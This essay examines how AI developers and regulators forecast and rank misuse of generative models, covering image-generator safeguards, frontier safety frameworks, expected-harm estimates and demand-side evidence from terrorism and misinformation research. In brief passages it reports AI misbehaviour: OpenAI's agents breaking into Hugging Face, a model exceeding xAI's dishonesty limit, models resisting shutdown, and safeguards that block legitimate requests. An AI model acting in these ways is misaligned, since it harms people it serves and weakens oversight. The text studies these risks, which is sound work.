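Foreseeing a misuse does not by itself determine whether a developer will block it. OpenAI had tried to prevent its DALL·E models from making any picture of a public figure. In 2025 it allowed pictures of adult public figures and let those who objected opt out. Fake pictures of politicians were still a risk, but OpenAI now gave more weight to satire, education and political speech.

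OpenAI also published figures showing that adding safeguards blocked more legitimate requests. It replayed thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get forbidden pictures from the system. With filters on prompts and images, the system avoided a forbidden result in 95.5% of cases and accepted 94.1% of legitimate requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the system avoided a forbidden result in 97.1% of cases but accepted 85.6% of legitimate requests.

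Current practice is similar, with a shorter list of risks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes better handling of dense text and a mode that reasons, searches the web and makes several pictures from one prompt. OpenAI names greater realism as the new safety challenge, because it could make political and sexual deepfakes more convincing. It also tested whether the model could draw infographics that would help a novice make dangerous substances such as toxins. A bioweapons expert judged that in a few cases it could, so OpenAI applied stricter biological safeguards to all of the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI found this risk, which few people would expect from an image generator, by asking what readable text in pictures allows.

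OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) lists new features including more consistent editing, drawing from a sketch, templates, shared prompts and faster output. Yet its paragraph on new safety challenges names only realism, in almost the same words as in April. One new safeguard suggests that OpenAI had also thought about editing, because it checks the uploaded picture and the written request together. This check makes sense because a holiday snapshot and a request for different clothes are each harmless alone, but together they may be an attempt to humiliate somebody.

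The card does not discuss how an abuser might use templates or shared prompts. A forecaster using the method would probably flag shared prompts, because a user who worked hard to get a request past the filters could then share it with many people who would never have written it.

### The method as a procedure

OpenAI does not set out its reasoning as a series of steps, but its documents suggest a procedure that any developer could follow:

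1. List the product's features, and those of the tools that people already have.
2. For each feature, and for features that work well together, ask what a user can now do that was previously impossible or much harder.
3. For each new action, ask who would want to do it and to whom.
4. Rank the resulting abuses, and design safeguards for the highest first.

*Imagen Editor and EditBench* (2022), a paper by Google researchers, carries out the second step well. It compares their inpainting tool with models that work only from text and identifies a risk specific to inpainting, which is that people could easily produce convincing misinformation on a large scale. Its example is a photograph of a politician edited to include an illegal drug. The researchers therefore watermarked the tool's output and avoided generating photorealistic faces. The paper is less thorough on the third step, since the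 same edit works equally well on a photograph of a teacher or a neighbour.

The procedure might give this result for an ordinary image editor. The rankings are rough judgements to show how the last step works.

| Feature | What it newly allows | Likely actor and target | Rank by number of cases | Rank by worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a photograph and keeps the likeness | Putting a private person in a sexual or compromising scene | A classmate, colleague or former partner, against someone they know | 1 | 2 |
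| Writes legible text | Altering a receipt or certificate | A petty fraudster, against a shop, insurer or employer | 2 | 4 |
| Produces photographic realism | Illustrating an event that never happened | A hoaxer or political campaigner, against a politician or the public | 3 | 3 |
| Draws detailed diagrams | Turning dangerous instructions into a simple visual guide | A would-be attacker, against the public | 4 | 1 |

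The features a developer ships don't determine how misuses rank by frequency or by severity. The two rankings differ most on the diagrams, because very few people want to make a toxin but one success could kill many. A developer who ranks by frequency will work mainly on fake nudes, while one who ranks by severity will work mainly on biology.

The table is also much smaller than a full analysis would be. Five features, six kinds of actor and six kinds of target give 180 combinations, and adding the ten possible pairs of features brings the total to 540. An analyst has to discard nearly all of them by judgement, which comes from knowing what abusers have done before.

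### Starting from the attacker or the victim

Security engineers distinguish three ways of building a threat model. In *software-centred* modelling, they start with the system's design and ask what could go wrong at each point. In *attacker-centred* modelling, they start with particular adversaries, their aims and their resources. In *asset-centred* modelling, they start with whatever needs protecting and look for every way an attacker could reach it.

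The feature method is mostly software-centred and brings in attackers and victims at the third step. This suits a developer, who knows the product in detail but very little about its future users. However, the analysis tends to leave out whatever lies outside the product. An asset-centred analyst who began with a schoolgirl's privacy would ask about the photographs on her public profile, the free apps her classmates use and the group chat where a picture would circulate, and would treat the company's editor as only one of several ways her privacy could be violated. An attacker-centred analyst would begin with a boy who wants to impress his friends, and might conclude that he will use whatever app one of them has already tried.

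OpenAI does look beyond the product in some of its testing. Its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, a submission to the US standards agency, describes red teaming (inviting people to attack a system to find its flaws) as covering both new capabilities and how outside factors might interact with the system's output.

In *What is the 'perverse customer journey'*, Henry Ajder, who has studied deepfakes since 2019, suggests mapping an abuser's steps and looking for places to add obstacles. Marketing departments map a "customer journey" for the opposite purpose, to find and remove obstacles that might make a buyer give up. Someone who wants fake audio of a politician has to find a voice-cloning tool, collect recordings, generate the audio and publish it. Search engines, app stores and forums can help them find the tool, cloud services and open-source libraries can help them generate the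 audio, and social networks and messaging apps can help them spread it. Ajder's possible obstacles include lower search rankings for abusive tools, withdrawal of payment services, biometric checks and watermarks.

Ajder's map covers aspects of misuse that a feature list mostly leaves out, especially channel and scale. It also explains why several modest obstacles may be worth having. If each of three obstacles independently turned away 30% of abusers, only about a third would get past all three. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because a determined abuser who gets round one obstacle is likely to get round the next. Ajder accepts that nobody can eradicate this kind of misuse and aims only to reduce it.

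### Foreseeability in law

The EU wrote a version of this view into its AI Act of 2024, which defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to estimate the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use. An ordinary image editor usually falls outside this category. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

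The same amendments applied foreseeability to image tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) banned AI systems that make realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Negotiators agreed on the bans after worldwide anger over non-consensual nudes made with Grok, according to the Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives 2 December 2026 as the date the bans start to apply.

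A company breaks the rule by offering a system intended for such material, such as an app sold for undressing people in photographs. It can also break the rule with a general-purpose tool if the tool's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, according to the wording available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In that case, the company is liable only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The official explanation counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently less likely. A photo editor that readily undresses people is therefore unlawful without a working filter but may be lawful with one. Companies may still develop the underlying capability.

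Whether a user breaks the law depends on their purpose. Someone who uses a poorly protected editor to remove tourists from a photograph does nothing wrong. The law also does not cover cartoonish pictures, or edits to existing intimate pictures that neither expose more of the person nor change the sexual activity shown.

In April 2026, the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch worried that a ban might reach too far, especially in open-source development. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that developers who take suitable precautions should not be liable when other people misuse their systems or get round the safeguards. The final rules partly address this concern by protecting developers who have adequate safeguards and by taking open-source release into account in the duty to correct later abuses. But developers must also allow for foreseeable ways round the safeguards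 that need no significant technical modification, so a filter that fails whenever a user rewords the request would probably not be enough. It is less clear how the rules apply when a user loads an adapter that somebody else made, because training the adapter may have been a significant modification but loading it can take a few clicks.

British ministers have also chosen to regulate tools by what they do. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included offences covering image generators made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material, and in December 2025 ministers announced plans to outlaw creating and supplying nudification tools. A test of what a tool was made or adapted for is narrower than the EU's test of what its maker should have foreseen.

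### Endless lists and missing checks

The usual objection is that a feature, like Gibson's stone, has endless possible uses, some of them harmful. OpenAI's head of model behaviour made a related argument in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written in March 2025, the week ChatGPT gained its new image generator. When a company weighs better memes against the chance that someone will use them to hurt people, it is comparing small everyday pleasures with imagined disasters, so the broadest restriction always looks safest. According to the essay, staff also regularly discover uses after a launch that they had never imagined.

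Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, had told Vox much the same about DALL·E 2: "There's a lot you can't predict". Both had a reason to favour release, and Brundage also mentioned that some researchers wanted DALL·E 2 released because competitors were catching up. But if users keep finding good uses that a company did not expect, they may find unexpected abuses too.

The best defence of this view is that a forecast can be useful without being complete. Developers can rule out most possible abuses by asking what a feature newly allows, since anyone can already write an insulting letter without a model. The EU's test of a "reproducible" outcome presumably rules out freak results too. Developers need to foresee the few abuses that will be common or very serious, and people outside the company can often foresee them too. In 2022 Denis Shiryaev, who runs an AI company, used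 inpainting in Stable Diffusion to turn a clothed photograph into a nude one as a test. He predicted a new "DeepNude scandal" once the public learned how easy it was, according to The Decoder's *Undressed by a prompt*.

Shiryaev's forecast specified both the output and the trigger, public awareness. But his comparison to DeepNude, an app that had made fake nudes three years earlier, shows that part of the forecast came from a past case. He could tell from the inpainting feature which tool people would use next, and from the earlier scandal what they would want from it. The forecast would have been harder to make from the feature list alone. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) explicitly combines both kinds of evidence, first reviewing what the models can do and then examining past cases in which people were harmed.

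Other critics accept the forecasts but doubt their importance. One blogger argued in *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation* in 2025 that two years of good deepfake tools had done minimal harm, but Ajder wrote in 2024 that schools faced an epidemic of pupils making deepfake pornography of their classmates. Both claims are impressions, and deciding between them would require counts of actual cases.

The more damaging objection is that developers seldom rank their lists or check them afterwards. OpenAI described the risk areas in its DALL·E 3 card as illustrative and not comprehensive, and neither of its 2026 image cards estimates which abuse will be most common. The figures in those cards measure how well the safeguards handle attempts that OpenAI thought of, and OpenAI warns that they don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Of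 3,112 images, 685 broke its rules, and the filters caught 658 of those. For Images 2.5, users would have seen an unsafe picture after 1.09% of such prompts, compared with 1.64% for the earlier model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A developer can check a forecast against ordinary use, and OpenAI has done so at least once. Before releasing DALL·E 3, it analysed more than 100,000 requests from a small group of early users. Fewer than 2.6% produced pictures of public figures, but the model sometimes drew public figures whom users had not named. OpenAI then extended its list of blocked names and added a filter on finished images. In the 2026 cards, it also describes moving from matching pictures to categories of forbidden content towards judging real harmful outcomes, and for Images 2.5 it looked at how harms appear in actual use. Neither card includes the number of blocked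 requests under each heading, so outsiders cannot compare the abuses OpenAI expected with the ones people attempted.

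## The view that measured dangerous capabilities should set priorities

Counting attempts only helps with abuses that people attempt often. A developer can learn a lot about fake nudes from a month of blocked requests. But no attacker is known to have killed thousands of people with a model's help, and a developer who waited to study the first case would be too late to prevent it. Supporters of capability thresholds therefore begin with a few outcomes that would be disastrous even once. They work out which abilities would let a model make each outcome more likely, and commit in advance to what they will do if tests find those abilities.

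Developers publish these commitments in *frontier safety frameworks*, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and sixteen promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the 2023 beta of its framework, OpenAI argued that preventing catastrophe requires "proactive, science-based determinations" of when a company can safely proceed.

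Past incidents are little help in estimating the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 90% if the first is right and 99.9% if the second is. Both forecasters expect a decade without an attack, so seeing one would barely help decide between them, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. By contrast, an estimate of the number of fake nudes that was wrong by the same factor would be exposed within weeks.

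### From a feared outcome to a safeguard

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets a threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company is concerned that a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, could cause an event with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

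Anthropic then divides the team's route into stages, from designing the agent to spreading it, and concludes that a lack of expertise is what stops such teams now. Only a small number of specialists, perhaps hundreds, could fill the gap, and the team would have to recruit one. A model crosses the threshold when it can do the specialist's part of the work, so that the team no longer needs to recruit anyone. Anthropic compares this with a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because if each model were compared with the one before it, small improvements could add up to a dangerous model without any single one looking important.

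Anthropic has a separate threshold for known weapons, which focuses on a different group of people, those with basic technical training such as an undergraduate science degree. The worry there is that many more people could attempt an attack.

Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use related tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's tests of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, 16 participants had 16 hours to work on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the submissions would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with a less capable Claude model. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how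 new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons.

The last step is to choose safeguards based on the result. For known weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security measures against theft of the model's weights. For new weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection.

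### What the three main frameworks cover

OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable, according to its announcement *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each tracked capability has a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires them during development.

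Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without further safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. A summary of this version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, divides the risks into two groups, one for misuse and the other for machine-learning research and misalignment. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

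| Risk | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, two thresholds | Yes, along with radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No threshold | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | No, dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
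| Misaligned AI | No separate category | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual imagery, impersonation, fraud | No | No | No |

In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

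### Expected harm

A rough calculation lies behind the choice of which risks to track. If each scenario $i$ is a particular kind of person attempting a particular kind of abuse, the expected harm is

$$H = \sum_i a_i\,s_i\,d_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the chance that the person makes the attempt, $s_i$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d_i$ is the damage if it does. To find a model's own contribution, a developer would compute $H$ with and without the model and take the difference.

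The following example uses invented numbers to compare a rare, severe harm with a common, moderate one. One unit is the harm done to one victim of a fake nude, and a death counts as 1,000 units.

| | Biological attack | Fake nude of an acquaintance |
|---|---|---|
| People who might do it | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Chance that each tries in a year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
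| Damage per success | 100,000 deaths, or 100 million units | 1 unit |
| Expected harm per year | 100,000 units | 50,000 units |

The biological attack has the higher expected harm, although on these numbers it would happen about once in a thousand years. Changing one assumption can easily reverse this ranking. If an attempted attack succeeds only once in 100,000 tries, its expected harm falls to 10,000 units, a fifth of the harm from fake nudes. The same happens if a death counts as only 100 units. If 5 in 100 users try to make a fake nude, the harm from fakes rises to 250,000 units and again exceeds the attack's. But if the attack would kill a million people, its expected harm is twenty times that of the fakes.

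The factors are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the total tenfold, but some factors could be wrong by much more than others. Surveys and company logs could probably show, to within a factor of two or three, how many people try to make fake nudes and how often they succeed. An estimate of the chance that an untested attacker succeeds with a biological weapon could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. How many fake nudes are as bad as one death is a moral question that measurement can't settle. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the numbers that are hardest to establish.

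The best priority may also differ from the largest expected harm. Suppose a developer could prevent 10% of the biological risk or 90% of the fake nudes for the same money. On the original numbers, working on biology would prevent 10,000 units of expected harm a year, and working on the fakes would prevent 45,000.

Developers rarely publish numbers of this kind. In its main claims, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and some harms as "likely" or "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. These claims concern the AI's own conduct rather than misuse by people, but they show how much even a detailed assessment relies on verbal estimates.

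Capability tests mainly give evidence about one factor, the chance of success, and that evidence is indirect. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises researchers who treat a model's success on hacking exercises as direct evidence of danger. A model may solve every exercise and still add little risk if criminals don't adopt it, or if their existing tools work just as well.

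### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The two score almost the same where the safeguards rarely interfere. For example, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% in a test of scientific research by AI agents.

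According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most Claude applications a weaker model answers requests that the safeguards flag. Opus 4.8 answers those about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers those about biology. A student with a general account and a hospital researcher with approved access can therefore ask the same question and receive answers from models of different ability.

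A framework that measures capability gives one result for both products because they share one model. The developer decides separately who can use which abilities. In affordance theory's terms, the model's capability is fixed while its affordances vary from user to user. Availability can also change while capability stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier Fable model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

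Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, yet cybersecurity is one of the two areas in which the company restricts Fable most heavily. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and considered tiered access as a possible response. It now uses tiered access without a cyber threshold, so a reader who relied on the list of thresholds would miss one of the company's main safeguards.

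Two levels of access help only while the company controls the weights. If it published them, every user would have the equivalent of Mythos and could remove whatever checks came with it. Security against theft matters for the same reason. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will hold against attackers who keep adapting, even for known weapons.

### How firm the thresholds are

A threshold can guide priorities only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's judgements about new models are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". Staff gather a lot of data, the numbers rise a little with each model, and then someone decides whether they have risen enough. He agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 and biology, but wants to know what score would have led to a different one. He also doubts this method will catch a sudden jump in advance.

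Anthropic's policy changes give this criticism some support. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger too early. That reasoning seems right, but the change leaves outsiders with less to check. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research again, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

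The promises attached to the thresholds have changed too. In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) replaced that version in February with one that separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company argues that if one careful developer pauses, the least careful ones set the pace of development. That may well be true, but the change weakens the link between a measured danger and a required response, which was the main attraction of thresholds.

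OpenAI had to work out part of its response late. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 version did not specify what the company would do when a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), when Astra was close to that level and OpenAI's own agents had already broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. The threshold had at least led OpenAI to identify the problem before release and spend money on it.

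The weakest example comes from xAI, which makes Grok. In its August 2025 framework, the company set a 50% limit on a model's rate of dishonest answers in a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. In the model's documentation, xAI argued that the risk was low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and was meant for programming. That argument may be correct, but a company that sets a limit and then explains away exceeding it has not really committed to the limit.

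### The harms that no threshold covers

None of the three main frameworks has a threshold for sexual imagery, voice impersonation or ordinary fraud. The companies deal with these misuses through other policies and safeguards. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to Google's other responsibility practices. OpenAI handles sexual deepfakes through product safeguards, such as the filters described in its image system cards. The EU also bans systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery.

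The expected-harm formula counts a million small harms the same way as one enormous harm, so it does not justify leaving these abuses out. The exclusion comes from a separate decision to consider only events that are individually severe. California's frontier AI law makes this explicit by defining catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The humiliation of a hundred thousand schoolgirls would not meet that definition, because each case is a separate incident.

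The best defence of this view is that common abuses produce evidence quickly, so ordinary product teams can respond to them, while companies need to make commitments about rare disasters before any evidence exists. This is a good reason for having separate documents, but a weaker one for giving rare harms the stronger commitments, because a threshold can delay a release, whereas a usage policy mostly lets a company act against users who have already done harm. The argument also depends on common harms being easier to undo. A bank can sometimes refund a defrauded customer, but a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her can't undo that.

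xAI's case shows how little a broad heading settles. xAI (2025) covered two categories in its August framework, malicious use and loss of control. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague is plainly using a model maliciously, so the heading was wide enough to include intimate imagery. The more specific dangers that xAI (2026) listed under it the following June were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyberattacks. Having the heading did not keep xAI from offering the picture editor that people used to make non-consensual nudes in late 2025. On 31 December, xAI (2025) replaced the August framework with a new one built on the same two categories, adding that they included catastrophic risk as California defines it.

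OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked it alongside cyberattacks and weapons, but the company removed it in April 2025, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said it would rely instead on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring after release. Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation", meaning a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. The company told Axios that its new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2025 policy because it considered the subject too poorly understood, and it still has no threshold for persuasion.

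OpenAI and Google DeepMind could both measure how persuasive their models were, but they still disagreed about whether persuasion belonged in a framework. They disagree about whether persuasion can cause severe harm and whether much can be learned about an election from a laboratory test. Measurement can show how close a model is to a threshold, but people first have to decide which dangers should have one.

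### Inflection points

The UK's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a broader approach. In *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues (2024) looked for "inflection points" at which generative AI could significantly increase the risk to society. They drew on the literature and the views of people working in government, and covered malicious code, radicalisation, and instruction in weapons and attack planning.

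They considered how ready malicious actors are to use the technology, whereas some studies follow only technical progress. In the expected-harm formula, readiness affects the chances of both an attempt and its success, so an inflection point can arrive without a new model. If an extremist group that has ignored chatbots for years recruits a member who knows how to use them, the risk rises although every test score stays the same. A threshold applied only when a company releases a model would miss the change.

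Readiness is much harder to measure than a model's ability. Developers can run the same tests on every new model, but to assess the people who might misuse it they would need information from police, intelligence agencies and researchers who watch extremist forums, and much of it would be secret or out of date. Janjeva and colleagues' three areas don't include sexual imagery or fraud, but their approach would suit both. For example, a boy who has never thought of making a fake nude may become ready to do so when a classmate shows him an app.

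## The view that demand and established practice decide

An extremist group keeps its enemies, beliefs and methods when it recruits its first competent chatbot user, and supporters of the demand view think these are the best guide to what the group will do next. They think a new model mostly makes familiar abuses easier, while the targets, outputs and channels of those abuses stay much the same.

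### The IRA's parking timer

Terrorism suits this view well because historians know a good deal about how terrorists used earlier inventions. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (*CTC Sentinel*), Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) describe the Memopark, a Swiss clockwork timer that reminded drivers when their parking was about to expire. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican armed group, found it a cheap and reliable way to delay a bomb and used it often. Gaver would call this a hidden affordance. Examining the timer alone would have given nobody a reason to single it out from other devices that measure an hour, but someone who knew that the IRA was already making time bombs could have guessed that it would try any cheap clock.

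Terrorists ignore most of the tools they could use, so Glazzard and colleagues looked for the properties that make a tool attractive to them, starting from two existing lists. In 2007 the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed nine criteria, whose initials spell MURDEROUS, for judging how attractive a method of attack is. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism and technology, later proposed ten for the technologies most useful to violent non-state groups. Glazzard and colleagues sorted all nineteen into three tests. *Capability* is what the tool can do, or what the user thinks it can do. *Availability* is how easily a terrorist can use that capability. *Effect* is what the use achieves, physically and psychologically.

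| Test | Clarke and Newman | Cronin | Verdict on generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, mature, customisable, concealable | Faster and cheaper propaganda and research, but little that is new |
| Availability | Undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe | Accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available | High in most places |
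| Effect | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective | Probably limited in the near term |

Glazzard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated either checklist empirically. The wording isn't settled either. In *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of Cronin's book, Hammes (2020) gives a list with membership of a cluster of technologies that strengthen one another, symbolic resonance, and openness to unexpected uses in place of "mature", "commercially available" and "customisable". An analyst could hardly apply the criterion of openness to unexpected uses before such a use had happened.

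Generative AI easily passes the availability test, although only 13% of people in Chad, a country with a severe terrorist threat, had internet access in 2025. On capability, it mostly makes existing work faster. A group can write propaganda and sift information about a target more quickly, but it could already study a site from a laptop. Glazzard and colleagues found many scenarios in which a chatbot leads to a new method of attack, but little evidence of a workable path from prompt to attack. Its effect is the most doubtful, because people resist persuasion and have limited attention, and everyone else competing for that attention can now produce more too.

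They find limited evidence of a step change in what terrorists can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, such as lone-actor violence and digital propaganda, rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism.

Some of this evidence is getting old. Glazzard and colleagues call terrorists' use of AI so far "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact", a phrase they took from a 2024 study by Janjeva and colleagues. Two months after their article, the same journal ran a feature by Adam Hadley, the head of Tech Against Terrorism. According to a summary by WaterISAC (2026), a security service for water utilities, the feature covered terrorists' increasing use of AI and the failure of the industry's safeguards. More use does not amount to a step change, but a conclusion based on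 low use needs regular checking.

The established practice described in the article also suggests that terrorists will adopt AI quickly for propaganda and slowly for weapons. They adopted newspapers, television and social media early, because terrorism is a form of communication. For attacks, they have preferred whatever is cheap and at hand, using knives and vehicles while presidents and prime ministers warned of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

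### Why some groups hold back

A tool can pass all three tests and still offend the people who might use it. Baele and Brace (2024), in *AI Extremism*, hold that whether a group acts on an affordance depends mainly on whether the action fits its norms and values, and on its own estimate of the benefits, costs and risks, given its resources and goals. They list four benefits of generative AI for propaganda: more output, wider reach across languages and styles, less labour, and new ideas.

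They weigh these against the risk of lower quality and two risks to reputation. *Legitimacy hazard* is the risk that a cleric or ideologue loses authority when followers discover that a machine produced the work. *Authenticity depletion* happens when a group relies so heavily on synthetic material that it seems hollow. Glazzard and colleagues find the two hard to tell apart. Legitimacy hazard seems to depend on exposure, whereas a group can look hollow even if it never hid its use of AI.

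Baele and Brace draw testable predictions from this. They expect the Islamic State to use AI for magazines and for posts by unofficial supporters, but to leave religious rulings and poetry to human authors. They also expect a group that is losing ground to accept more risk and use AI closer to the centre of its message. At the other extreme, supporters of the Islamist preacher Muhammad Qasim spread fake endorsements from well-known Islamic scholars in several languages. Their three most common hashtags received over 540 million views on TikTok, though Baele and Brace think the campaign sacrificed legitimacy and authenticity for this reach.

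Better models have already weakened the quality objection. Baele (2024), in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, showed leading experts synthetic paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines and synthetic posts in the style of incel forums, online communities of men resentful about their lack of sexual partners. The experts rated the synthetic texts highly credible and were confused about which texts were real. Reputational risks need not shrink as models improve, because followers may object to a machine-written sermon however well it reads.

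### Multiplying what people already want and can do

Kentaro Toyama arrived at a more general version of the demand view by studying projects that brought computers to poor communities. Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, argues that technology multiplies human intent and capacity but cannot replace either. In symbols, which Toyama doesn't use, the effect $E$ of a technology would be roughly

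$$E = T \times C \times I ,$$

where $T$ is the power of the technology, $C$ is what its users are able to do, and $I$ is their intent, positive for good aims and negative for bad ones. If $C$ or $I$ is zero, a more powerful tool achieves nothing. On an additive theory, the same tool would give everyone the same boost.

The amplification comes from differences in people's access to the technology, their capacity to use it, and what they want to do with it. Toyama illustrates capacity with a thought experiment. A university researcher and a very poor farmer each get an internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher will raise far more because of education, contacts and confidence that the computer did not supply.

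Toyama's idea also applies to misuse, though he wasn't writing about it. If a fraud gang cheats 100 people a month and an amateur cheats one, a voice-cloning tool that triples what each can do raises those numbers to 300 and three. The abuse grows most where it was already common, so a forecaster who knew only about the tool could not tell where to expect the largest increase.

### Readers who don't want more false news

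Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that reader demand limits the spread of false stories. Such stories were already easy to produce, and many went unnoticed. Producing more would increase their spread only if readers wanted false stories that they could not find, and the paper reports no sign of such unmet demand. The average internet user reads very little misinformation, while a small, vocal group reads a great deal. Everybody has the same access to it, so what distinguishes that group is low trust in institutions and strong partisanship. Similarly, conspiracy theories are easy to find online across the world, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

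They answer the worry about quality by pointing out that most people read far more reliable news than misinformation. By their rough calculation, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation. On personalised falsehoods, they reply that the main constraint is the cost of reaching people, which generative AI does little to lower.

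The 2024 elections tested the argument fairly directly and supported it. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) found that the outsized effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. Simon and Altay were also two of the three original authors, so their review is not an independent check. The 2023 essay also relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, as its authors acknowledge. It drew no firm conclusions about places such as Burkina Faso, where Baele and Brace report that fake accounts run by Russia's Wagner Group spread deepfakes.

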